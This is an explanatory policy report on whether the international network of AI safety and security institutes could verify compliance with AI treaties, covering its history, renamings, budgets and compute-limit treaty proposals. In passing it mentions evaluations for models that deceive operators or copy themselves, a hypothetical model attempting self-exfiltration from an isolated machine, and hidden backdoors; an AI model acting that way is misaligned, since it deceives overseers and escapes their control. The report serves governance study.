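# The international network of AI safety institutes as verification infrastructure for AI treaties

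## What the institutes and their network are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. A year later, ten governments linked their institutes, or offices that do similar work, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. "AI safety institute" is still the most convenient term for all these bodies.

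Some published plans for a safe transition to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) depend on a treaty that would limit or license AI development. Such a treaty needs someone who can check whether its parties comply. The Network is a natural candidate because its members already test AI models for governments and compare their methods across borders.

### What an institute does

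Governments have asked these institutes to research AI risks, test new models, and write guidance for companies and public bodies. The Washington think tank CSIS observed in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that it is unusual for one agency to do all of this. It reasoned that AI is developing quickly and many scientific questions are still open, so governments need their own experts in all three areas.

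Testing is the institutes' most important work for a treaty. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper for UK AISI, the British government said it wanted to find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, and how it might affect society, for instance through manipulation or bias. It also wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold when testers attack them, and whether the model has abilities that could cause people to lose control of it, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without help. Ministers argued that only a government can run some of these tests, because those involving national security require very sensitive knowledge.

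They kept the institute's authority small, though. UK AISI is not a regulator, it bears no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it does not set out to declare any system safe. Ministers also conceded that evaluations might miss the full extent of what a model can do. For models to test, they relied on goodwill: leading companies had pledged priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, and the government meant to seek the same for the institute. The American body works by consent too. Among the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is that of making voluntary agreements with developers. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American government's measurement and standards agency, and CAISSI's home.)

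In UK AISI's founding paper, ministers listed research projects that the institute might take up. One of these, on methods for checking whether developers comply with the AI rules of Britain or other countries, comes close to treaty work. The institute was not a regulator, so somebody else would presumably have done the checking.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The first two institutes date from the days around the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October, as his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. It opened on the summit's second day. The Frontier AI Taskforce supplied its first staff and its chair, Ian Hogarth, and the government had by then agreed to partner on testing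 with the United States and Singapore, according to its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023).

The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced its institute during the summit (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). It placed the institute inside NIST, a standards agency, to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers. The department promised that the institute would work with similar ones in allied countries, including Britain's.

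The leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from the main AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, at Bletchley for a session on testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), records a division of labour that still shapes the field. Each government recognised that it had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. Governments would share the results with other countries where a model was due to be deployed, when this was safe, secure and appropriate.

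That arrangement suits partners who trust one another. Each government is responsible for the developers in its own country and reports on them to the others. Between rivals under a treaty, the arrangement would be much weaker, because each state would judge its own companies and the others could not independently check whether its reports were honest.

The same ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul, where on 21 May 2024 they agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In this short text, the signatories declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. They listed steps they might take towards a common understanding, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building evaluations together, but qualified most of these with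 "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and created no body.

The same day, Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, announced that her department would bring the institutes together near San Francisco later in the year (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, 2024). According to CSIS, Japan, Singapore and the EU had followed the first two institutes with institutes or offices of their own in early 2024, Canada and South Korea had announced plans for theirs, and the American and British institutes had signed a memorandum on close collaboration that April.

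The Network launched in San Francisco at a meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members were, and in late 2026 still are:

- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The list differed a little from the one in Seoul. Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement, took part only through the EU, as Adan, Guest and Araujo noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, was not a member, as Silicon UK noted in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024).

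The United States was the network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists three topics on the agenda: risks from synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products), and risk assessment for advanced systems. Members had a first joint test of one Meta model to discuss, and had agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content rather than to testing or risk assessment. Synthetic content causes serious harms, including AI-made sexual images of children, fraud and impersonation, but research on them does little to show whether a state is secretly training a forbidden model.

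The United States also announced a task force to test models for national security risks. Its experts came only from American agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. Some of the most sensitive testing was therefore assigned to a national body outside the Network from the start.

### What the members agreed to

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its founding document, a mission statement of about a page, on 21 November. In it the members describe their institutes and offices as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum that brings technical expertise together. They chose four areas of work. In research, they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems with the wider scientific community and to share the most relevant results. In testing, they plan to work towards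 common best practices, perhaps by running joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. Guidance means developing shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test. Inclusion means giving countries at every level of development access to information and tools.

The statement qualifies each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members undertook all of the work "in line with our mandates". The launch gave no institute new powers at home. The statement is not a treaty and sets up no secretariat. It gives no member the right to inspect a company or a data centre in another member's territory, and it obliges none to hand over models or even test results.

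Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues found that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was better regarded as a gathering of entities than as an entity in its own right. They proposed voting rights for core members, lower tiers for everyone else, and a secretariat with a few permanent seats, probably for the British and American institutes. In December 2025 the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, a role in which it helps to shape the common work, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). This is a lighter arrangement than a secretariat with the power to instruct members.

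Adan and colleagues gave two practical reasons for the Network's light structure, both of which would complicate any attempt to strengthen it. Companies let institutes test their models voluntarily, and might stop if they knew the results would go to nine other governments, leaving the institutes with less to share. Some results, such as those on a model's skill at cyberattacks, also bear on national security, so a government may not want to show them to every other member.

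The members are also less alike than their shared name suggests. The EU's seat belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), the think tank CFG described the office as the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers and concluded that it was not really an AI safety institute. Resources also varied widely. CFG put the initial investment in the British institute at over £100 million and the American institute's funding for 2024–25 at $10 million. The AI Office shows that a member can have legal force behind it, but its powers come from EU law, and membership of the Network does not extend them to anyone else.

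### Evaluation, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate three activities that require different powers. One is evaluation. Suppose two states agree that neither will permit a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A company in the first state gives its newest model to an institute, whose biologists and engineers try for two weeks to get usable instructions out of it and fail. The result of this evaluation applies only to the copy they tested, with the tools and time they had.

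The second state also needs to know whether that copy is the model the company actually runs or a weakened version made for the testers, and whether the company or a military laboratory has trained a stronger model in an undeclared data centre. Verification, the process by which one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping it, has to address both questions. More testing of the submitted copy will not answer the second, because somebody has to look at places and machines that the developer did not offer to show.

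If inspectors find a hidden model, somebody must order the company to shut it down or penalise the state that sheltered it. Such enforcement requires authority over companies or governments, which a laboratory or inspector does not gain by making a correct finding.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), British ministers also used the word "verify", but in a narrower sense. They complained that most evaluations of advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. A public institute improves on this because its staff can run their own tests on the same model and check the company's account. Any treaty verifier would need to do this kind of checking, but the institute's checks still begin with a model that the company has chosen to disclose.

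An evaluation also doesn't establish compliance by itself. Someone has to decide whether the model crosses a threshold, and ministers defined evaluations in the same paper as something other than a pass/fail test. The Network has not been an obvious body to set that threshold either. Adan and colleagues advised members not to take up the question of acceptable risk, because it depends more on values than on evidence. A treaty would have to set the threshold itself and then ask the testers whether a given model crosses it.

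It would be very useful to have testers in different countries who can answer that question in the same way. If one state's institute rates a model as harmless and another's rates it as dangerous, the parties to a treaty with a capability limit will end up arguing about method. Governments now look to the Network for comparable measurements. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, which recognises that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. They also called for urgent results on verification but did not name a body to deliver them. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the signatories, but the United States was not.

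A verification system would need a legal mandate to check compliance, access to the models, measurements that both sides accept, visibility into the computing hardware that developers use to train and run them, and a membership that includes the states whose compliance is in doubt. Which of these does the Network supply?

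## What treaty-based plans need a verification body to do

The answer depends on what a treaty limits. Most published plans limit training rather than finished models, and they state the limit in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to need more than 10^25 FLOP for its training, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.)

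Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of MIRI's draft, that they would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, whereas anyone who knows the number of chips and how long they will run can estimate the FLOP. AI safety institutes' main skill is testing models, but under a compute limit much of the checking takes place before there is a model to test.

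Proposed compute limits vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) gives an example limit of 10^27 FLOP in its *Appendix B*.

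These limits determine how small an operation the verifier has to find. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips and assume that each performs about 10^15 operations a second in training. Sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^21 FLOP in under a day. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips nearly four months. A well-funded university lab could therefore break the lower limit, while the higher one affects only very large data centres.

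### The plan that relies on institutes

Only one of the detailed treaty plans gives AI safety institutes a central role. Scholefield and colleagues call it a conditional AI safety treaty. The condition, as the Existential Risk Observatory explained in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, is a finding by the institutes that the risks of AI have become unacceptable. (Two of the three authors work at the Observatory.)

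The proposal does not specify a compute threshold. The institutes would set and revise it and decide how to calculate it, and they could add measures other than compute. Developers above the threshold would have to let institutes or other public bodies test their models during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Testers would have grey-box or white-box access, so they could study some or all of a model's inner workings instead of only its answers to questions. Accredited private auditors could separately examine how well a developer protects its information and manages risk. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective.

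The paper is less consistent about who can stop a model's development. Its abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Its recommendations divide that authority between the institutes and the states that have joined the treaty. The institutes decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the states should make sure that development pauses, and they "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement.

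It also matters which institute makes the finding. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. Between the United States and China, this would have the same weakness as the Bletchley arrangement. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they don't say which institution.

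The institutes would also need a rule for doubtful cases. Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, it may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe.

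Scholefield and colleagues come closer to the second view. Under their treaty, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and they may demand a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. AI evaluators cannot estimate risk that precisely, and Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. If the institutes applied the standard strictly, they might have to stop every model above the threshold.

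*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also starts from the institutes, but its plan works within single countries. Each government would turn its institute into an independent regulator. A developer would need a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a data centre or cloud provider would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100 H100s. The second limit supports the first, because a data centre small enough not to need a licence would have to run at full capacity for more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

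The regulator proposed in ControlAI's brief could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and seek criminal penalties, and its board could order a shutdown. But the brief includes no way for one country to check another, so a treaty between countries with such regulators would still need a verifier.

In September 2024, a group of leading scientists from East and West made a much looser proposal. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that they called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and help states agree on how to prepare for advanced AI. The Network already does some of this among its ten members, but convening authorities is a modest task compared with policing a limit on training.

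### Plans that call for a new body

Most other authors propose a new organisation. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, combines national and international institutions. In its "Phase 0", countries would create regulators and pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The national regulators would run a licensing system, watch for AI systems that improve themselves, and allow deployment only if the developer has made a valid safety case. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique, describes this phase as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models.

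In "Phase 1", *A Narrow Path* adds international institutions to keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer. One is GUARD, a joint project for AI research and development. The plan assumes that national regulators would be adequately independent of politics, but its critics doubt that this would hold in China. If the critics are right, other states could not rely on what a Chinese regulator told them, and the international institutions would need to be able to get the information themselves.

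MIRI's draft is the strictest of the detailed plans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished it under the same title in July, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference. It has four main limits:

- Developers must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP and obtain approval before they start.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP in any training run, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception.
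- Owners must keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, under monitoring.

The cluster rule makes the training limits enforceable. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could exceed the reporting limit undetected, but would find it impractical to reach the banned level.

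The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. The compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years earlier, so a fixed limit would gradually lose its effect.

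The proposed treaty would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without further approval. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. To check the research ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. No AI safety institute has a comparable task, and the work would probably suit an intelligence service better than a laboratory.

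A new Coalition Technical Body would do the routine checking. An Executive Council would sit above it and decide by consensus. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It reports its code, data and compute estimate to the technical body. Inspectors from both countries go to the data centre and confirm that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Each side must agree in writing before training begins. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

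An undeclared data centre would be harder to deal with. A state that suspects one can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the host has not opened voluntarily. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

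Besides the Council, Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each run their own verification using their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or generated. A blocked inspection would itself be a warning. With credible evidence, a state could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyber sabotage or military strikes against the facilities concerned. The Council would review such actions, again by consensus. In practice, the technical body would supply much of the evidence, and each country would judge it for itself.

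MIRI's earlier proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave a central international agency the power to authorise AI activities. The later version gives more of the authority to the two leading powers, which would use their existing intelligence services, so it relies even less on states trusting a verifier.

Scher and colleagues name no AI safety institute in their draft and give testing a minor role. The technical body may test models trained within the limits, mainly to check whether the limits still make sense. Institutes might contribute more while governments prepare for a treaty. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, including research on evaluations, an American team to assess domestic and foreign models, and work with China on evaluation standards for risks such as biological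 weapons.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty can use little testing only if existing models cannot do much of the research leading to superintelligence. In August 2025, they thought models were not obviously capable enough to do so, but this may not last. If models can do that research, limiting training is not enough, because a state could make progress by running the models it already has. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would then also have to control use, and that this would be harder to check. Models have become much more capable since they wrote, so a treaty negotiated now might need more testing than their draft provides.

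Other plans rely more on hardware or on a joint laboratory. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes an American pause and licensing system, followed by a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report their compute use directly to the agency. The agency would agree limits with its member states, which would write them into law, and it could lower the limits as algorithms improved. *Keep the Future Human* also describes chips that need repeated permission to keep working, so the authority could stop a model by withholding permission, without sending anyone into the building.

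*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. The organisation could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to computing power. States would keep their own means of stopping development, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention, partly to guard against the organisation becoming too powerful.

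Tolga Bilge's separate treaty proposal, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and no one, including the lab, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) also includes a joint lab, but classifies AI by risk level rather than by a fixed compute threshold. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (early 2026) adds another design for joint development, with a plain-English draft treaty in an appendix.

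A joint lab would simplify part of the verifier's job. If only one laboratory in the world may train large models, any large training run elsewhere breaks the treaty, whatever the resulting model can do. Someone would still have to detect such runs and test the joint lab's models.

Treaty plans therefore do not generally assume the Network. Scholefield and colleagues' plan does, but it also needs China, which does not belong to the Network. ControlAI's plan builds on individual institutes, and the scientists' statement builds on a body to convene them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would build on existing bodies where possible, but they also suggest a new agency to set standards and monitor compliance. MIRI, Aguirre and most of the others start with a new organisation.

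### The functions of a verifier

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that a verifier has to detect: a forbidden training run in a known data centre, and a data centre that is undeclared or breaks the rules. The paper calls for reliable warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

A verifier may have very little time to detect a violation. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in less than three hours, and 10,000 would pass it in a little over a day. Annual visits would not catch such a run in time. A verifier would need to monitor large data centres continuously and have a way to find undeclared ones.

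The plans divide this work into seven functions. The table shows who would perform each one in the three plans that describe their institutions most clearly.

| Function | Scholefield and colleagues: conditional treaty | Scher and colleagues: MIRI's draft | ControlAI: national regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count compute | Cloud providers report use to a designated authority; states track chips | Technical body tracks chips and monitors their use; the US and China check separately | Data centres and cloud providers track hardware and identify customers |
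| Confirm which model was trained | No set procedure; audits during development would help | Technical body compares declared work with reruns and may request copies of models | No set procedure |
| Test the model | AI safety institutes or other public bodies | Technical body, mainly to revise the limits | Regulator sets safety standards and licenses developers |
| Inspect sites | States or an international institution | Inspectors on site; challenge inspections with the Council's consent | No set procedure |
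| Protect secrets | Auditors check developers' information security | Supervised access to data; inspectors may not take data away | No set procedure |
| Judge violations | Institutes judge risk; states enforce the treaty | Executive Council; each state also judges for itself | Regulator |
| Order a halt | States | Technical body can pause approved runs; states must stop forbidden ones | Regulator's safety board |

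Counting compute and testing a model produce different kinds of evidence. One developer might use a better method to build a dangerous model while staying below a FLOP limit, and another might exceed the limit and build a harmless one. Under MIRI's draft, the second developer has broken the treaty, but the first may not have, unless its method falls under the research ban. Under the conditional treaty, crossing the compute threshold leads to tests, and what happens next depends on the institutes' judgement of the risk.

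A verification body also needs to confirm that the model it tests came from the training run the developer declared. The technical body MIRI proposes could repeat some of the declared calculations and check whether the results match. Aguirre suggests a cryptographic proof that particular code, data and compute produced the model.

Protecting secrets makes every other function harder, because a verifier that sees more could leak more to a rival company or government. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would look at training data on site, with a log of who saw what, and states would get no access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed. But the technical body would still have to pass its own information to the United States and China, so a company would have to accept that a foreign rival's government might learn a good deal about its work.

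The powers to judge violations and to stop them depend least on technical skill. Wasil and colleagues leave open what powers an international institution should have and how it should make decisions. ControlAI would give both powers to a domestic regulator. Both treaty plans leave the final decision to governments, so a forbidden training run could continue even if the verifier did its technical work perfectly.

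## How the renamings changed mandates, money and independence

Any treaty that relied on the institutes would have to work with them as they are after four renamings. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its own in June, and the Network changed its name in December. The American body changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. None of the current names includes the word "safety". Treaty negotiators would care less about the names than about whether the institutes still study the risks a treaty covers and can report results their own governments dislike.

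### Britain turns to security

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

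The institute's founding paper of 2023 already covered weapons and cyberattacks, but the emphasis on crime was new. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), partly on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. He also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier models.

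The institute gave up work on bias, which the founding paper had also covered, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with these subjects elsewhere, for example through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. A treaty on superintelligence could work without the institute covering either subject.

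Loss of control matters far more to such a treaty, and the press release does not mention it. Kyle's letter suggests that the government had not lost interest, though a reader in February 2025 could reasonably have concluded that it had. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". His tone had been lighter in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he also told his audience that Britain would see none of AI's economic benefits unless it could mitigate the risks.

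In the letter, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction that is missing from the press release. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run it. British testers can therefore study a Chinese open model without asking anyone in China.

Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, instead took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. It noted that several big AI companies had just announced plans to put their models to such uses. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess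 risks, so AI Now's interpretation relies heavily on the timing of the companies' announcements. If AI Now is right, other parties to a treaty would have reason to worry, because an institute that helps the armed forces adopt a model has a motive to find that model acceptable.

### The United States turns to standards and competition

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new centre's tasks, which the table compares with those the department announced for the original institute in November 2023.

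| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Develop guidelines to measure and improve security; help industry write voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Testing | Provide test environments for researchers | Lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security |
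| Foreign AI | Not listed | Assess adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors, and the state of international competition |
| Relations abroad | Work with similar institutes in allied countries | Guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; ensure American dominance of international standards |

Much of the testing work survived. The centre stayed inside NIST and would still rely on voluntary agreements with developers. It would develop test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, an arrangement that resembles the task force the previous administration had set up at the Network's launch. It would also be the main contact in government for AI companies that wanted their models tested.

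Lutnick's department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This wording fits poorly with treaty-based plans, which aim to stop a dangerous system before anyone has built it. But a risk can be demonstrated before it has caused any harm. If testers put a model on an isolated computer and it tries to copy itself to another machine, they have evidence about loss of control. The three examples follow the words "such as", so the list does not exclude this kind of test, though the department did not request it.

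The instruction on foreign regulation is a bigger problem. If the United States joined a treaty and its partners asked CAISI to help write the testing rules, the centre's staff would be under a standing instruction to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. Every strict test would burden some American company. A president who signed a treaty could change the instruction, but until then other governments would have good reason to ask whose interests the centre represented in a technical argument.

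Lutnick promised both that standards would no longer limit innovators and that their systems would remain secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" but still thought the administration had committed itself to AI standards, with secure innovation in place of safety.

### The Network narrows to measurement

The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. UK AISI announced the new name on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the British government published a press release the next day.

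The 2024 mission statement had four parts: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government described a shared focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. That focus covers testing and much of the research and guidance. Inclusion has no clear place in the announcement, although Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, said the Network would help partners develop ways to test advanced AI.

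The reasons for the work changed more than the work itself. In 2024 the members wanted to understand the risks and capabilities of advanced systems. The British press release of 2025 refers to capabilities but never uses the word "risk". It presents public trust as a condition for adopting AI, which would in turn bring innovation and jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the Network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress.

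This probably matters little for a future verifier, since the members had no inspection powers to lose and comparable measurements are what a treaty could most readily use. The new purpose could still matter when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Finding that out is part of the job for a group that exists to understand risk, but a group that exists to build trust in AI might be tempted to keep it quiet.

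The change did not apply to the members' own names. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea each have an AI Safety Institute, and Australia announced one only weeks before the San Diego meeting. The name of France's institute includes *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. The EU's AI Office never had "safety" in its name. Of the ten members, only Britain and the United States removed "safety" from a national institute's name, but these two have held the Network's leading roles.

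### "Super Intelligence"

The latest American change began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in all official communications, as the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reported. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

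NIST edited its web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The relabelling was incomplete, because the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its name now puts innovation before standards, but the centre is still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and still works on testing.

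On 24 November it published NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. To measure it, an evaluator might ask one group of amateurs to plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help and another to plan it with only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. Luca Righetti's proposed bioweapon trial would also measure uplift. A treaty that limited what models can do would need good methods for measuring it, regardless of what the American government called the technology.

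The vocabulary could still cause trouble in negotiations. Treaty plans use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, but American officials must now use nearly the same word for all AI, including systems much weaker than people. A clause that simply banned superintelligence would therefore be ambiguous to American officials. Negotiators would need to define the banned systems in the treaty, by training compute or by performance on particular tests.

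### What became of the American centre

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. CFG also gave a figure of $10 million for 2024–25, so the changes of name seem to have made no difference to the centre's funding, although inflation has slightly reduced its value.

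Ten million dollars is very little for the job that some treaty plans describe. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including office space and equipment, it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Forty people could hardly monitor all the American chip clusters that MIRI's draft covers, and they would also need to check the clusters in China.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, for the job and replaced him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to the Washington Post,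 as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

If the Post is right, the White House was already deciding in the spring who could run the centre, and would reject a candidate over a former employer. That would seriously handicap a testing body, because many of the people who know how to draw out a frontier model's best performance learned to do it at one of the few companies that build such models. A verifier would need rules about former employers, since a director might favour an old company or hold a grudge against it, but it should apply them equally to every company and publish them before hiring anyone.

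Fall resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, then ran both NIST and the centre. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman was already reviewing candidates. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent head.

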